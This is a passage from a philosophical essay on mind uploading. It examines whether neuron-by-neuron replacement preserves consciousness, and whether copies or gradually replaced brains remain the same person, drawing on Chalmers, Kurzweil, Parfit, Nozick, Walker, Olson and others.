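Both arguments require that clear-headed people are roughly right about their own experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this would hold during the replacement. If the new circuit sends exactly the same signal to the front of the brain as the neurons did, he does not find it at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. One reader sided with Chalmers in the comments, correctly noting that Chalmers had never called the unnoticed change a contradiction. But Chalmers still relies on how well introspection works in ordinary people, who have not had a visual cortex replaced with a chip.

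Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue can say that Joe's judgements about his experiences used to be reliable because the same tissue caused both. On this view, the surgeon's replacement parts cause the judgements without the experiences, so Joe's past reliability is no evidence that his judgements are still correct. Similarly, a fuel gauge may be accurate for twenty years, but if a mechanic replaces the sensor in the tank with a part that always signals "full", the driver can't use the gauge's record to judge how much petrol is left.

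Chalmers would answer that nothing in Joe has malfunctioned. But according to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block thinks it natural to say that Joe does have a disorder, since the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely. Insisting that Joe must be healthy because he functions like the original fan judges health by function alone, and whether function is all that matters is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to state and defend his assumptions about introspection more clearly, but he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument, because something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case.

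Block's objection seems logically right to me, but anyone who accepts it has to grant that a sincere, intelligent patient who reports a vivid headache may have almost no headache, and that neither the patient nor the doctor could ever find out.

### Whether experience must either vanish or fade

Mogensen himself replies to the third step of the fading argument, which allows only two possibilities for experience. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H2O and no other clear, drinkable liquid is water. He adds that the pattern is holistic, meaning it links activity across large parts of the brain. As the surgeon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must consist of neurons.

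On this account, the patient definitely has the original vivid experience early in the series and definitely has none at the end. In between, there is no fact of the matter about whether the patient has the vivid experience, but the patient definitely has no other. Experience does not fade, so Joe does not see pink and is never definitely wrong about a faded experience. No single neuron marks the point where experience stops.

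Mogensen also questions one of Chalmers's reasons for ruling out a sudden disappearance of consciousness. Chalmers thought it bizarre that a field of experience might blink on and off as someone switched a single neuron in and out. But some researchers think ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them, and nobody would notice the gaps, because there is no experience during them.

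The reply lets someone who already holds a biological theory consistently reject Chalmers's conclusion, but it gives no independent reason to hold such a theory. If the reply is correct, patients could also pass from definite experience to none without having a reason to stop the operation at any stage.

### Whether the physical wiring matters

Chalmers believes that his argument extends to ordinary computers. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one. Each person then takes on the work of more neurons, and fewer people are needed, until one person does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. The result is close to Searle's Chinese Room, and Chalmers accepts that the whole system would have experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them. The argument would then apply to a program that only calculates what a brain made of chips would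 do, as well as to such a brain itself, provided that the marks on paper still affect one another in the same causal pattern as the neurons did.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a reason to doubt that consciousness would survive neuron-by-neuron replacement. It ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the physical parts of a system together constrain its past and future states beyond what the parts would do separately. A network with feedback loops can have a high Φ, while a network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, even if both give the same outputs for the same inputs.

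Advocates of the theory, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch, conclude that a conventional computer could simulate a human brain in full detail yet have almost no conscious experience. The simulated neurons may influence one another as neurons in a brain do, but the transistors running the simulation do not interact in that way.

The theory therefore treats Moravec's patient and Chalmers's patient differently. Moravec's surgeon moves the brain's work into a computer beside the table, so the patient's consciousness would gradually fade, even as the patient pressed the button and reported no difference. A patient who received separate chips, each physically connected to its neighbours as the old neuron had been, might stay conscious. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version of the operation, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons and occasionally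 combines several of the resulting programs into a more efficient one. That shortcut could endanger the patient's consciousness even on Chalmers's view, because it might not preserve the organisation inside the clumps.

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Its advocates must also accept that a patient's reports may not match the patient's experience, which Chalmers finds incredible. But someone can reject the theory and still doubt that a computer simulating neurons one at a time has the causal organisation of a brain.

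### Whether anything else could do a neuron's work

The second step of the fading argument requires an artificial part that does everything a neuron does. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that such a part is far less plausible than philosophers once supposed, because a neuron does much more than fire or stay silent. In the brain, the chemistry that keeps cells alive also carries information. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy, but neurons also respond to it as a signal. A chip that ran on a battery would still have to detect ATP and release it at the right moments.

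Neurons also change as they work. A replacement that matched a neuron's responses on the day of the operation would have to learn and adapt as the neuron would have over the following years, or the patient would gradually come to think differently. The neuron may also be the wrong part to replace, since a single branch of a neuron can produce local signals that rarely reach the rest of the cell. Other cells matter too. In fruit flies, support cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Chalmers had allowed for this by having the surgeon replace the support cells as well, but every addition makes the artificial parts harder to build.

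Cao points out that simulating less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computing. A chip that simulated all this chemistry in a working brain would have to keep up with the living cells around it.

Alfredo Parra once relied on the replacement argument as a reason to care about digital consciousness, but in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (2025), he now thinks that people should abandon the idea.

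Cao's own claim is more limited. She writes that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which says only that *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experiences. Chalmers makes the same point in reply to people who, like Penrose, think that neurons do something no computer can calculate. If silicon can't do a neuron's work, the silicon brain in the argument could never exist, but the principle could still be true. However, if only another neuron can perfectly replace a neuron, the principle is of little use to anyone hoping to merge with a machine, because it covers only perfect substitutes. Cao is more hopeful about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter.

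In his chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, the biochemist Michael Denton objected to the whole idea of swapping parts. A machine's parts have the same properties whether or not they are assembled, but Denton argued that an organism's parts depend on the whole for their form and behaviour. Kurzweil replied in the same book that engineers could also build machines on organic principles.

Surgeons remove diseased brain tissue and their patients often recover well, so Denton's contrast is too sharp if it means that removing part of a brain always destroys the rest. But the remaining tissue adapts to the loss, and an artificial part would have to keep adapting with it. This supports Cao's point about neurons that change as they work.

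### The chip test

In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed turning the thought experiment into a real one. In her chip test, surgeons use a chip to replace a brain region that supports part of a volunteer's conscious experience, then ask the volunteer what has changed. If the volunteer reports a loss, such as a missing part of the visual field, the chip has failed. If the volunteer notices no loss, that counts as evidence that such chips can support consciousness.

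Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call the test promising but think it has an "audience problem". The test needs to convince people who suspect that a silicon system might lack experience however well it performs. Those people should be just as suspicious of a volunteer's report once silicon has helped to produce it. If a chip sent the right signals to the rest of the brain, the volunteer would report no change whether or not any experience had been lost.

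Chalmers wrote in 1995 that there was no point in performing the switching experiment, because he already knew that he would report a constant shade of red. He still thought that the report would leave him more convinced, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. But if both sides predict the same report, hearing it gives neither a reason to change their mind. The sceptic can also challenge the fading argument in this way, since anyone who doesn't trust the reports of a fully silicon brain has no obvious reason to trust those of Joe, who is half silicon.

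The test might still be useful with imperfect chips. Suppose engineers reproduced a region's electrical firing but not its chemical signals, and volunteers then said colours looked washed out. Researchers would learn that the missing chemistry affected how people judge their experience, and they could try again with a better chip. As the chips improved, the complaints would stop, and researchers could learn nothing more from the test.

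### Continued experience and the same person

If Chalmers's premises are true and engineers can build the parts, the person who exists after the operation will have experiences just like the patient's. Having those experiences is not enough to make that person the patient, because a silicon duplicate made from a harmless scan would have them too while the patient was still alive.

Chalmers comes close to this problem when he explains why the switch should control only a small part of the brain. If it replaced as much as half, he writes, one might reasonably say that flipping it created a new person, who would not be expected to notice any change. His argument therefore assumes that the same person exists before and after each small swap. Whether that person still exists after the last swap is a question about identity that facts about how the experiences feel cannot settle alone.

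## The pattern view of the person and the problem of copies

In Kurzweil's view, a person is a pattern. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) rejects the idea that he is the particular molecules in his body and brain, because the body keeps replacing its molecules while he carries on. The way they are organised persists. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for hours or years. So perhaps, he writes, he is a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time.

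Moravec had proposed much the same theory in *Mind Children*, under the name "pattern-identity". Mark Gubrud, a critic of uploading who writes on emerging technologies, quotes Moravec's summary: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

Kurzweil had put the idea more boldly in 1999, claiming that people would be "software, not hardware" and could survive accidents by keeping backups. Someone careless about backups would lose only the time since the last one.

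The stream and software analogies support different conclusions. Ripples persist in a stream because the flow at each moment produces the flow at the next. If an engineer built an identical channel with identical rocks a mile away, the water there would make the same ripples, but nobody would say that the first stream had moved. A program, by contrast, remains the same program whether it runs on two computers at once or sits unused on a disk for years. Kurzweil needs people to be like software, because a stream cannot be backed up. But he argues that people are patterns because they outlast their molecules, which shows only that they are like streams.

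### The sleeping copy

Kurzweil raises the problem of copies against his own view. He supposes that engineers will one day be able to scan his body and brain while he sleeps, in enough detail to build a copy that passes a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, so that nobody could tell it from him. He writes that he "may beg to differ" if they tell him the next morning, as good news, that he now exists in a more durable material and that they won't be needing his old body and brain.

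He concludes that the copy is not him. He may not even know that it exists, and although it remembers having been him, it has experiences of its own from the moment it begins. If the engineers copied him and then destroyed the original, he thinks, that would be the end of him, even if the copy impersonated him so well that no one knew the difference. (He then argues that gradual replacement would end him too.)

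This is hard to reconcile with what he promised in 1999, since restoring a dead man from a backup means copying him and losing the original. He already saw the difficulty then. When an imaginary reader complained that a scan would leave her behind in her old brain, he admitted to "a little glitch in this regard" that he was sure more thought would fix. The 2002 essay ends with the problem unsolved, and Kurzweil (2023) republished the essay almost unchanged in *Who am I + What am I*.

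Neither of Kurzweil's reasons is very good. A man with amnesia may not know that he once robbed a bank, but he is still the robber, so Kurzweil's ignorance of the copy does not prove that the copy is somebody else. Their different experiences don't prove it either, because everyone's experiences today differ from yesterday's. The philosopher Mark Walker (2011) adds in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that if copies wake at the same instant in identical rooms, their experiences have not yet diverged, and it is already unclear who they are. The story is still convincing, because in the morning there are two men, and the one in the bed seems to be the one who lay down in it.

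Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, bases an argument on a similar case. Engineers upload a man called Dave without harming him. There is then BioDave, who still has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer.

1. If the original survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, then he is not Dave when the procedure destroys the original.
3. So when the procedure destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave.

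The second premise is plausible because DigiDave himself is the same in both cases. Destroying a brain in another room does nothing to him, so it is hard to see how it could turn him into Dave.

### Why sameness of pattern is not identity

The first premise of that argument relies on an intuition about Dave. A second argument relies only on the logic of identity and two copies. Identity is one-to-one, because each thing is identical with itself and with nothing else. It is also transitive, so if the morning star is Venus and Venus is the evening star, the morning star is the evening star. Suppose engineers make two perfect copies, A and B, of one person.

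1. If sameness of pattern is enough for identity, then A is the original person.
2. For the same reason, B is the original person.
3. So A is B.
4. But A is not B, because A can be on a train while B is in the bath, and one of them can die while the other lives.
5. So sameness of pattern is not enough for identity.

The argument leaves open whether pattern is *necessary* for survival, and whether pattern together with some further condition would be enough. It also gives no reason to doubt that the copies are conscious. Chalmers applies his principle of organisational invariance to experience but not to identity. A molecule-for-molecule twin would feel just as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

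Searle asked in The New York Review of Books who would vote and own the house if there were a thousand copies of a person. A parliament could settle these questions by law, perhaps by holding a lottery for the house. But as Walker says of such a lottery, the winner would have no intrinsic quality that the losers lacked, so the draw could not reveal who the real person was. Chalmers finds it natural that BioDave, the biological original, should keep Dave's possessions and friends while he is alive, because he is Dave. If a scan destroys the original and leaves a thousand equally good copies, none of them can claim the house for that reason.

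### Ruling out branching

One repair is to say that a person survives only if exactly one later being continues the pattern. This rules out survival in what philosophers call branching, where one person has two or more equally good continuers. A no-branching condition removes the contradiction, but it makes a person's survival depend on events that never physically affect them. Suppose a scan destroys a woman's body and a single copy of her wakes up in Paris. On this view she has survived. If a technician in Tokyo had made a second copy from the same scan, she would have died, although the copy in Paris would be no different.

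Kurzweil's backups would then be dangerous to own, because starting one by mistake while its owner was alive would create a second continuer. Taken strictly, the condition even implies that the man who hears the good news in the morning is not the man who went to bed, since the copy also continues that man's pattern.

Robert Nozick avoided this last result in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) by ranking the candidates. According to his closest-continuer theory, a later being is the original person if it continues that person closely enough, and more closely than anything else does. Kurzweil in his bed has the old body as well as the old mind, so he continues the original more closely than the copy does. If the engineers had destroyed his body during the scan, the copy would have been the closest continuer, and therefore Kurzweil. Nozick therefore has to reject the second premise of Chalmers's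 argument.

Nozick illustrated the theory with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose three members go on meeting in Istanbul and hear that all the others are dead. They are now the Vienna Circle. If they later learn that nine members have been meeting in America, the Istanbul group turns out to have been only an offshoot.

This seems reasonable for a discussion group, where it matters little which set of people has the name, but it is much stranger for a person. If the engineers leave Kurzweil's body alone, he wakes up in it and the durable copy is someone else. If they destroy his body, he wakes up in the copy. Chalmers notes that some people will find this makes survival "an unacceptably extrinsic matter", one that depends too much on things outside the person. The theory also doesn't help with Searle's thousand copies because, as Walker points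 out, it gives no way to choose among equally good ones. A person who would have survived as one copy would therefore not survive as a thousand.

### Parfit's teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. He presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. Parfit thought that the difference between life and death could not depend on something trivial, and he concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

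Some years later he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. He steps out of the cubicle and complains to the attendant, who explains that the new scanner records travellers without destroying them. Parfit's replica is on Mars as usual. The scanner turns out to have damaged his heart, so he will die within days, while the replica lives on.

Parfit considers a case, which Chalmers also describes, in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies and both halves keep working well. If only one half had survived, most people would say that the person had survived. The success of the other operation does not make the first any less successful, so it is hard to believe that the person dies when both succeed. Yet the two resulting people cannot both be identical with the original, because they are not identical with each other. Parfit infers that people have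 reason to want what he calls relation R, rather than identity. Relation R is the continuity of memory, intention, belief and character, and one person can have it with two successors at once.

Parfit accepts that the argument from two copies proves they are not both the original, but in his view this matters much less than it seemed to and is no reason to fear the scanner. He thinks preferring one's own body to an exact replica is like preferring one's own wedding ring to a perfect copy, an attachment he calls merely sentimental.

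On Parfit's view, the man with the damaged heart should regard his coming death as about as good as ordinary survival, because his replica will love his wife and finish his book. Likewise, Kurzweil, sitting up in bed, should not much mind if the engineers take his old body away. Few people could believe this about themselves, and Walker reports that Parfit had some doubts about whether he would survive teletransportation. Chalmers still thinks that treating the upload as a case of division is the best reply an optimist about uploading can give, although he says it raises awkward questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave. He is inclined to be optimistic himself, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

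### Walker and Cerullo on being in many places

Walker wants to keep the word "identity" but distinguish two senses of it. He borrows the distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who observed that a printed page contains about twenty *the*'s (tokens) although English has only one word "the" (a type). Similarly, Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but anyone can still read the play. Walker thinks a person is both a type and a token. A scan that destroys the body ends the token, but the type continues in every copy. If the scan leaves the original alive, the original is the same person in both senses and the copy in only one, which explains why the original has the better claim to the house.

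To show that the type matters, Walker imagines that aliens visit someone who will, within twelve hours, have a massive stroke that destroys many memories and damages the person's intelligence. The aliens cannot prevent the stroke, but they can make a replica with healthy arteries, and they insist that only one of the two may live. Most of the people Walker asked would rather the replica lived. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, to exclude those who only want to spare their families a burden. It is hard to know whether respondents really manage to set their families aside.

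In another of Walker's stories, hidden machines scan everyone each night, vaporise their bodies and leave duplicates in their beds. Walker thinks that people who discovered this would not decide they were one day old and stop looking after their children. He is probably right, but the duplicates would have the memories and affections of the people they replaced, so they would carry on in the same way whether or not they were those people.

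Walker also appeals to the law. If courts treated every replica as a new person, a man could plant a bomb and have a machine replace him with a replica, who would be innocent of the crime. Walker thinks this gives society a reason to count psychological continuity as survival. But a rule can be useful without being true, and this one would be awkward to apply if the machine made a thousand replicas of the bomber.

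A more serious weakness in the comparison with *Hamlet* is that a person has experiences and a paperback does not. Nothing valuable is lost when a paperback burns, because its contents exist in other copies. A person's experiences happen to a token, because the type is an abstract object and cannot taste coffee or fear the scanner. Walker says it may be rational to give up one's token identity for immortality and greatly enlarged powers, but another token would enjoy them.

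In *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), Michael Cerullo argues that consciousness continues wherever a person's psychological structure continues, and that it can continue in several selves at once. On his view, after a harmless scan, the patient's consciousness continues in both the brain and the upload, and neither is a mere copy. A patient therefore need not fear a scan that destroys the brain, as long as the upload runs.

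This view fits the way both successors would remember the operation, but it is open to the argument from two copies. BioDave and DigiDave cannot feel each other's headaches, so they are two people, and if each is strictly identical with Dave, the contradiction returns. Cerullo could reply that he means a relation that can branch, unlike strict identity. His position would then be close to Parfit's, with the added claim that Dave's own consciousness continues in both. But it is unclear what Dave should then expect. He can't look forward to waking up both in bed and in the computer at once, because nobody will have that experience.

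The philosopher David Lewis found a way to say that both people survive a division without giving up strict identity. He held that if a person later divides, two people were there all along, sharing one body until the division. This view is consistent, but it implies that the number of people now asleep in Kurzweil's bed depends on whether engineers copy him tonight.

### Olson's view that people are animals

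Eric Olson rejects the views described so far. In *The Human Animal* (1997) he argues that each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. When a person sits in a chair, there is a human animal in that chair. It has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If the person were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair having the same thoughts, and neither could tell which of them it was. Olson concludes that there is only one thinker, the animal.

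An animal lasts as long as its biological life goes on. A scanner can send information about an organism to a computer, but this does not move the organism, just as faxing a letter does not move the paper. Olson therefore does not need the argument from two copies, because even a single perfect upload would be a new thing, and the person whose brain the scanner destroyed would be dead.

Olson's view has its own unwelcome results. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain responsible for thought and memory, into another body, she would stay behind in her original body, and someone else would wake up with her memories. If an accident left her permanently unconscious but alive, she would still exist. Critics who share Olson's doubts about uploading can avoid the first result by saying that people go where their brains go. But they would still have to explain why a living brain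 matters more than the mind it supports, even though the mind was the reason for following the brain rather than the body.

### Dembski and the soul

A soul that cannot divide would also solve the problem of copies, because at most one of Searle's thousand could have it. William Dembski, who had moderated the 1998 discussion, defended a view of this kind in his chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a shortened version of his 1999 essay for the magazine First Things. He defines a machine as a system fully characterised by its physical parts and their motions. Replacing a part of such a system with a physically indistinguishable one does not alter it. Dembski calls this the replacement principle, and infers that a machine and its replica are identical, whatever their histories. If people were machines, a good enough replica of a person would therefore be that person.

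Dembski thinks that people are not machines. He prefers the older idea of a substantial form, a principle that unifies a thing and maintains its identity over time, to Descartes's separate spiritual substance, because he sees no coherent way for such a substance to interact with the body. He never says outright what would happen to someone who made a copy of themselves. But if a person's identity depends on something that the physical parts do not determine, duplicating those parts gives no reason to think that the copy is the same person.

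The replacement principle does not establish as much as Dembski claims. If a mechanic swaps identical wheels between two cars, neither car changes in any way that matters, and there are still two cars. "Identical" can mean exactly alike or one and the same, and Dembski shifts from the first meaning to the second. A materialist can also hold that an object's history matters to what it is. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, but it is still a forgery.

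In *The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski answered Kurzweil's reply to the chapter with a different argument, that a pattern means something only to someone who interprets it. Kurzweil explains the interpreter as another pattern, which Dembski argues leaves nobody to interpret it. Kurzweil had joked that if Dembski's extra-material stuff existed, he would like to know where to get some, and Dembski replied that the "I" who wanted it was that stuff. Dembski suggests that the mind relates to the brain as a reader does to a book, so scanning a brain would produce a second copy of the book but no second reader.

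Appealing to souls is difficult because nobody can observe them. If the sleeping man's soul passed to the copy during the night, both men would still remember going to bed and claim to be Kurzweil, and no test would show that the one in the bed was wrong.

Gubrud accuses defenders of uploading of relying on a soul without admitting it. He argues that they all have to introduce some word, such as "pattern", "process" or "essence", for the thing that supposedly moves from the brain to the machine. Otherwise they would have to say that engineers had made a copy and killed the patient. Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded", reached the same conclusion. The charge is fair when advocates talk of a mind leaving one body for another, since copying a file leaves the original on the first computer. But a pattern is a poor substitute for a soul, because it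 can be in many bodies at once and people traditionally supposed that a soul could be in only one.

### The views compared

Kurzweil's conclusions about the sleeping copy agree with Olson's on both kinds of copying, although Kurzweil never suggests that he is essentially an animal. His promise of backups requires the version of the pattern view in the first row.

| View | The scan leaves the original alive | The scan destroys the original |
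|---|---|---|
| Pattern view with no added condition | Original and copy are both the person, which is a contradiction | A single copy is the person; two copies produce the contradiction again |
| No-branching condition | Taken strictly, neither is the person | A single copy is the person; if there are two or more, none is |
| Nozick's closest continuer | The original is the person | A single copy is the person; if there are several equally good ones, none is |
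| Parfit | What matters continues in both | What matters continues in every copy |
| Walker | The original is the same type and token; the copy is only the same type | The type continues and the token ends |
| Cerullo | The person's consciousness continues in both | The person's consciousness continues in every copy |
| Olson | The original is the person | The person is dead |
| Soul view | The original is the person, if the soul stays where it was | No copy is the person, unless the soul moves to it |

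## Whether gradual replacement preserves a person where copying does not

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel easier about gradual replacement, because nobody is ever switched off and no second claimant appears. In his 2002 essay, Kurzweil argues that this comfort is false. He had already decided that a copy made while he slept would be somebody else, and he continues from there:

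1. If engineers copy Kurzweil and then destroy the original, that is the end of Kurzweil.
2. If they replace him gradually instead, they end up with the same thing: the equivalent of the new Kurzweil, and no old one.
3. So the two procedures are entirely equivalent. (This step carries the weight of the argument.)
4. So gradual replacement is also the end of Kurzweil.
5. But his body already replaces its own material all the time and keeps only the pattern.
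6. So he is constantly giving way to someone else who merely seems a lot like him.

Kurzweil put the last step of his argument as a question. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject an earlier step, and the weakest is the claim that gradual replacement is equivalent to copying. Kurzweil infers this from the fact that both procedures leave the same thing behind. The inference works only if a person's survival depends entirely on what exists afterwards, and many facts also depend on the past. If two men are sitting in identical houses, and one bought his while the other broke in, inspecting the houses won't show which man is the owner. If survival depends on the past as ownership does, one artificial brain could be Kurzweil's and another exactly like it could be a stranger's. But anyone who takes this view has to explain what about the history of gradual replacement keeps a person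 alive.

The argument also works in reverse. People survive the ordinary turnover of their molecules. If gradual replacement is the same kind of process, they survive that too, and if copying is equivalent to gradual replacement, they survive copying. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't show whether to fear both procedures or neither.

### How Kurzweil's answer changed

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), repeated the dilemma and described gradual replacement from the patient's point of view. Surgeons replace his brain one tiny part at a time, and after each replacement he is still there. "At the end of the process, I'm still myself", he writes, but in the next paragraph he concludes that gradual replacement "also means the end of me". He asks at what point his body and brain became someone else's, and leaves the question open. Despite these dilemmas, he says, he remains a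 "patternist".

He did draw one practical conclusion, about cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope of reviving them. Many of the proposed methods would rebuild the patient from new materials, so he thought the man who woke up would be "Ray 2", someone else. Yet in the same book, as quoted in Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), he looks forward to "backing ourselves up" and so eliminating most causes of death. A man restored from a backup surely has no better claim to be the original person than one rebuilt after freezing.

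By 2012, Kurzweil had decided that gradual replacement preserves a person's identity. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, an excerpt from his book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2012) argues that a copy made overnight, "You 2", is conscious but is a different person. He says a patient whose brain is replaced part by part remains the same person throughout, because "There was never a you and a You 2; there was only you." He admits that this patient ends up "entirely equivalent" to You 2, but argues that the artificial parts will do no more harm to the continuity of a person's identity than the body's natural replacement of its cells and molecules.

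In 2005 Kurzweil left open whether gradual replacement would be the "end of me", but by 2012 he had concluded that the person would survive it. His view of copies did not change. According to Bauer's *The Problem of Smith*, Kurzweil still holds in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), as he did in 2012, that a copy probably isn't you but that you would survive the gradual replacement of your neurons.

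Kurzweil never withdrew his claim that gradual replacement and copying produce equivalent results. His later view, that replacement preserves the person and copying does not, is consistent only if identity depends on how the result came about. In that case, a person is more than a pattern. He wrote in 2012 that people are a pattern that "has stability and continuity", but only the continuity distinguishes the person whose parts were gradually replaced from You 2, the copy. A backup lacks this continuity, so his later view rules out the immortality through backups he promised in 1999.

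### What neurons keep for a lifetime

The 2012 answer relies heavily on natural turnover, which Kurzweil overstates. He wrote in 2002 that the particles in his body and brain were completely different from those of a few weeks before, and that even neurons, which persist as cells, change their molecules within weeks. In 2005 he wrote that a microtubule, one of the filaments that give a neuron its structure, has a half-life of about ten minutes. He said the actin filaments in a neuron's branches last about forty seconds, the proteins that power the synapses about an hour, and one type of receptor at the synapses about five days.

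All of these are short-lived proteins, and he inferred from them that a neuron changes *all* of its molecules within a month. DNA is an exception, because a cell makes new DNA mainly when it is about to divide, and neurons in the adult cortex do not divide. In *Retrospective Birth Dating of Cells in Humans* (2005), Kirsty Spalding, Jonas Frisén and colleagues tested this with a form of carbon dating. Nuclear weapons tests had roughly doubled the carbon-14 in the atmosphere by 1963, and the level then fell steadily, so the amount in a cell's DNA shows approximately when the cell formed. Neurons from the visual area at the back of the brain were as old as the person, so their DNA was about that old too, apart from stretches that the cells had repaired.

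Some proteins and RNA last too. Jeffrey Savas, Brandon Toyama and colleagues (2012), in *Extremely Long-Lived Nuclear Pore Proteins in the Rat Brain*, found proteins in rats' neurons that the cells did not replace, including parts of the channels through which molecules enter and leave the nucleus. Sara Zocher and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong persistence of nuclear RNAs in the mouse brain*, found RNA in the nuclei of some brain cells that lasted at least two years, about the lifespan of a laboratory mouse.

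Kurzweil is therefore not "a completely different set of stuff" from one month to the next. A materialist could say that he survives because his lasting molecules do, but those molecules are an odd basis for personal identity. The DNA in a neuron is nearly the same as the DNA in a liver cell, and its sequence holds no record of the person's childhood. Few people would think a drug was killing them if it slowly replaced the DNA in their neurons with identical copies. Kurzweil can fall back on the weaker claim that people survive the loss of most of the matter in their brains. Chalmers relied on a similar claim in Carl Zimmer's 2010 Scientific American article, arguing that being the same person can't require a particular set of atoms, since neurons break down and rebuild their molecules every day.

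However, the weaker claim doesn't support the comparison with artificial parts. When a neuron replaces a protein, it builds the new one to the same design from the same kinds of atoms, and the cell stays alive. Replacing the neuron with a chip changes the material and the design, and removes the cell. Natural turnover is good evidence that people can outlast particular molecules, but it is no evidence that they can outlast the neurons of their cortex, because the body hardly ever replaces those.

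### One per cent a month

Chalmers gives an argument for survival that depends much less on biology. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that has the same functional organisation, until no biological brain remains after 100 months. For this argument, Chalmers assumes that Dave has the same sort of experiences throughout.

1. After each month's operation, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
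2. If that is true of every month, then Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave at the start.
3. So Dave after 100 months is Dave.

The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity repeatedly, so an opponent has to say that one of the operations ended Dave's existence. Chalmers replies that the surgeons could replace smaller portions, down to single neurons. An opponent who still insisted that one step was fatal would be claiming that replacing one neuron can kill a person. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so this opponent would also have to consider whether losing one had already been fatal.

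The argument has the same form as the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough removals a single grain is a heap. Each step seems plausible, but the conclusion is false. Chalmers accepts that a critic could similarly reply that identity has borderline cases or that survival comes in degrees. Dave might survive to a large degree as next month's Dave and to a smaller degree as the Dave of several years later, so that the operations slowly kill him. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive and asks why anyone should think Dave is dying by degrees rather than living on.

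Wiley and Koene (2016) reply to the comparison with heaps in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. Everyone agrees that a mound of sand differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is only where the change occurs. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all, so a critic who treats it as a heap puzzle has assumed the answer.

They are right about that, but it doesn't rescue Chalmers's premises. The same kind of reasoning leads from a true premise to a false conclusion when applied to sand, and not knowing beforehand how Dave's case ends doesn't make it reliable for Dave. Chalmers's conclusion gets more support from the fact, independent of the chain, that the man at the end has the memories, character and experiences Dave would have had anyway.

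Wiley and Koene summarise Parfit's spectrum cases. One series keeps a person's psychology the same while replacing more and more of the person's cells. Another keeps the physical material and mixes in more and more of someone else's memories. Parfit then combined the two. At the far end of the combined series, nothing of the original person's body or mind is left, and it is hard to believe that the person is still there. Parfit concluded that for cases in the middle, "Is this still the same person?" is an empty question, one that need not have an answer even for someone who knows every other fact.

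Dave's mind stays as it was, so he belongs in the purely physical series, where it is hardest to argue that anyone has been lost. The survival of the patient in Kurzweil's 2012 story is less certain. That patient's operations also bring improvements, such as a better memory, so both brain and mind change, as in Parfit's combined series. Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, warns in Nautilus that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives as long as each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But here the person at the end may really differ from the person at the start, so the objection about heaps applies fully.

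Wiley and Koene point out that an eighty-year-old may remember nothing of his childhood, yet nobody concludes that the child died. Perhaps a person who was gradually enhanced into a posthuman would survive in the same way. However, a child grows into the same kind of being as its parents, while the enhanced person would become a different kind of being.

Weir describes two views of identity that lead to different replies to Chalmers. On the intuitive view, if a "hemisphere upgrade" replaced half of your brain with silicon circuits, there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether you would be the one who wakes up. This view implies that Dave either survives all 100 months or stops existing at one particular operation. On the revisionary view, which Parfit defended, asking whether Dave still exists after fifty months may be like asking whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. The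 answer depends on a partly arbitrary choice about how much continuity to require.

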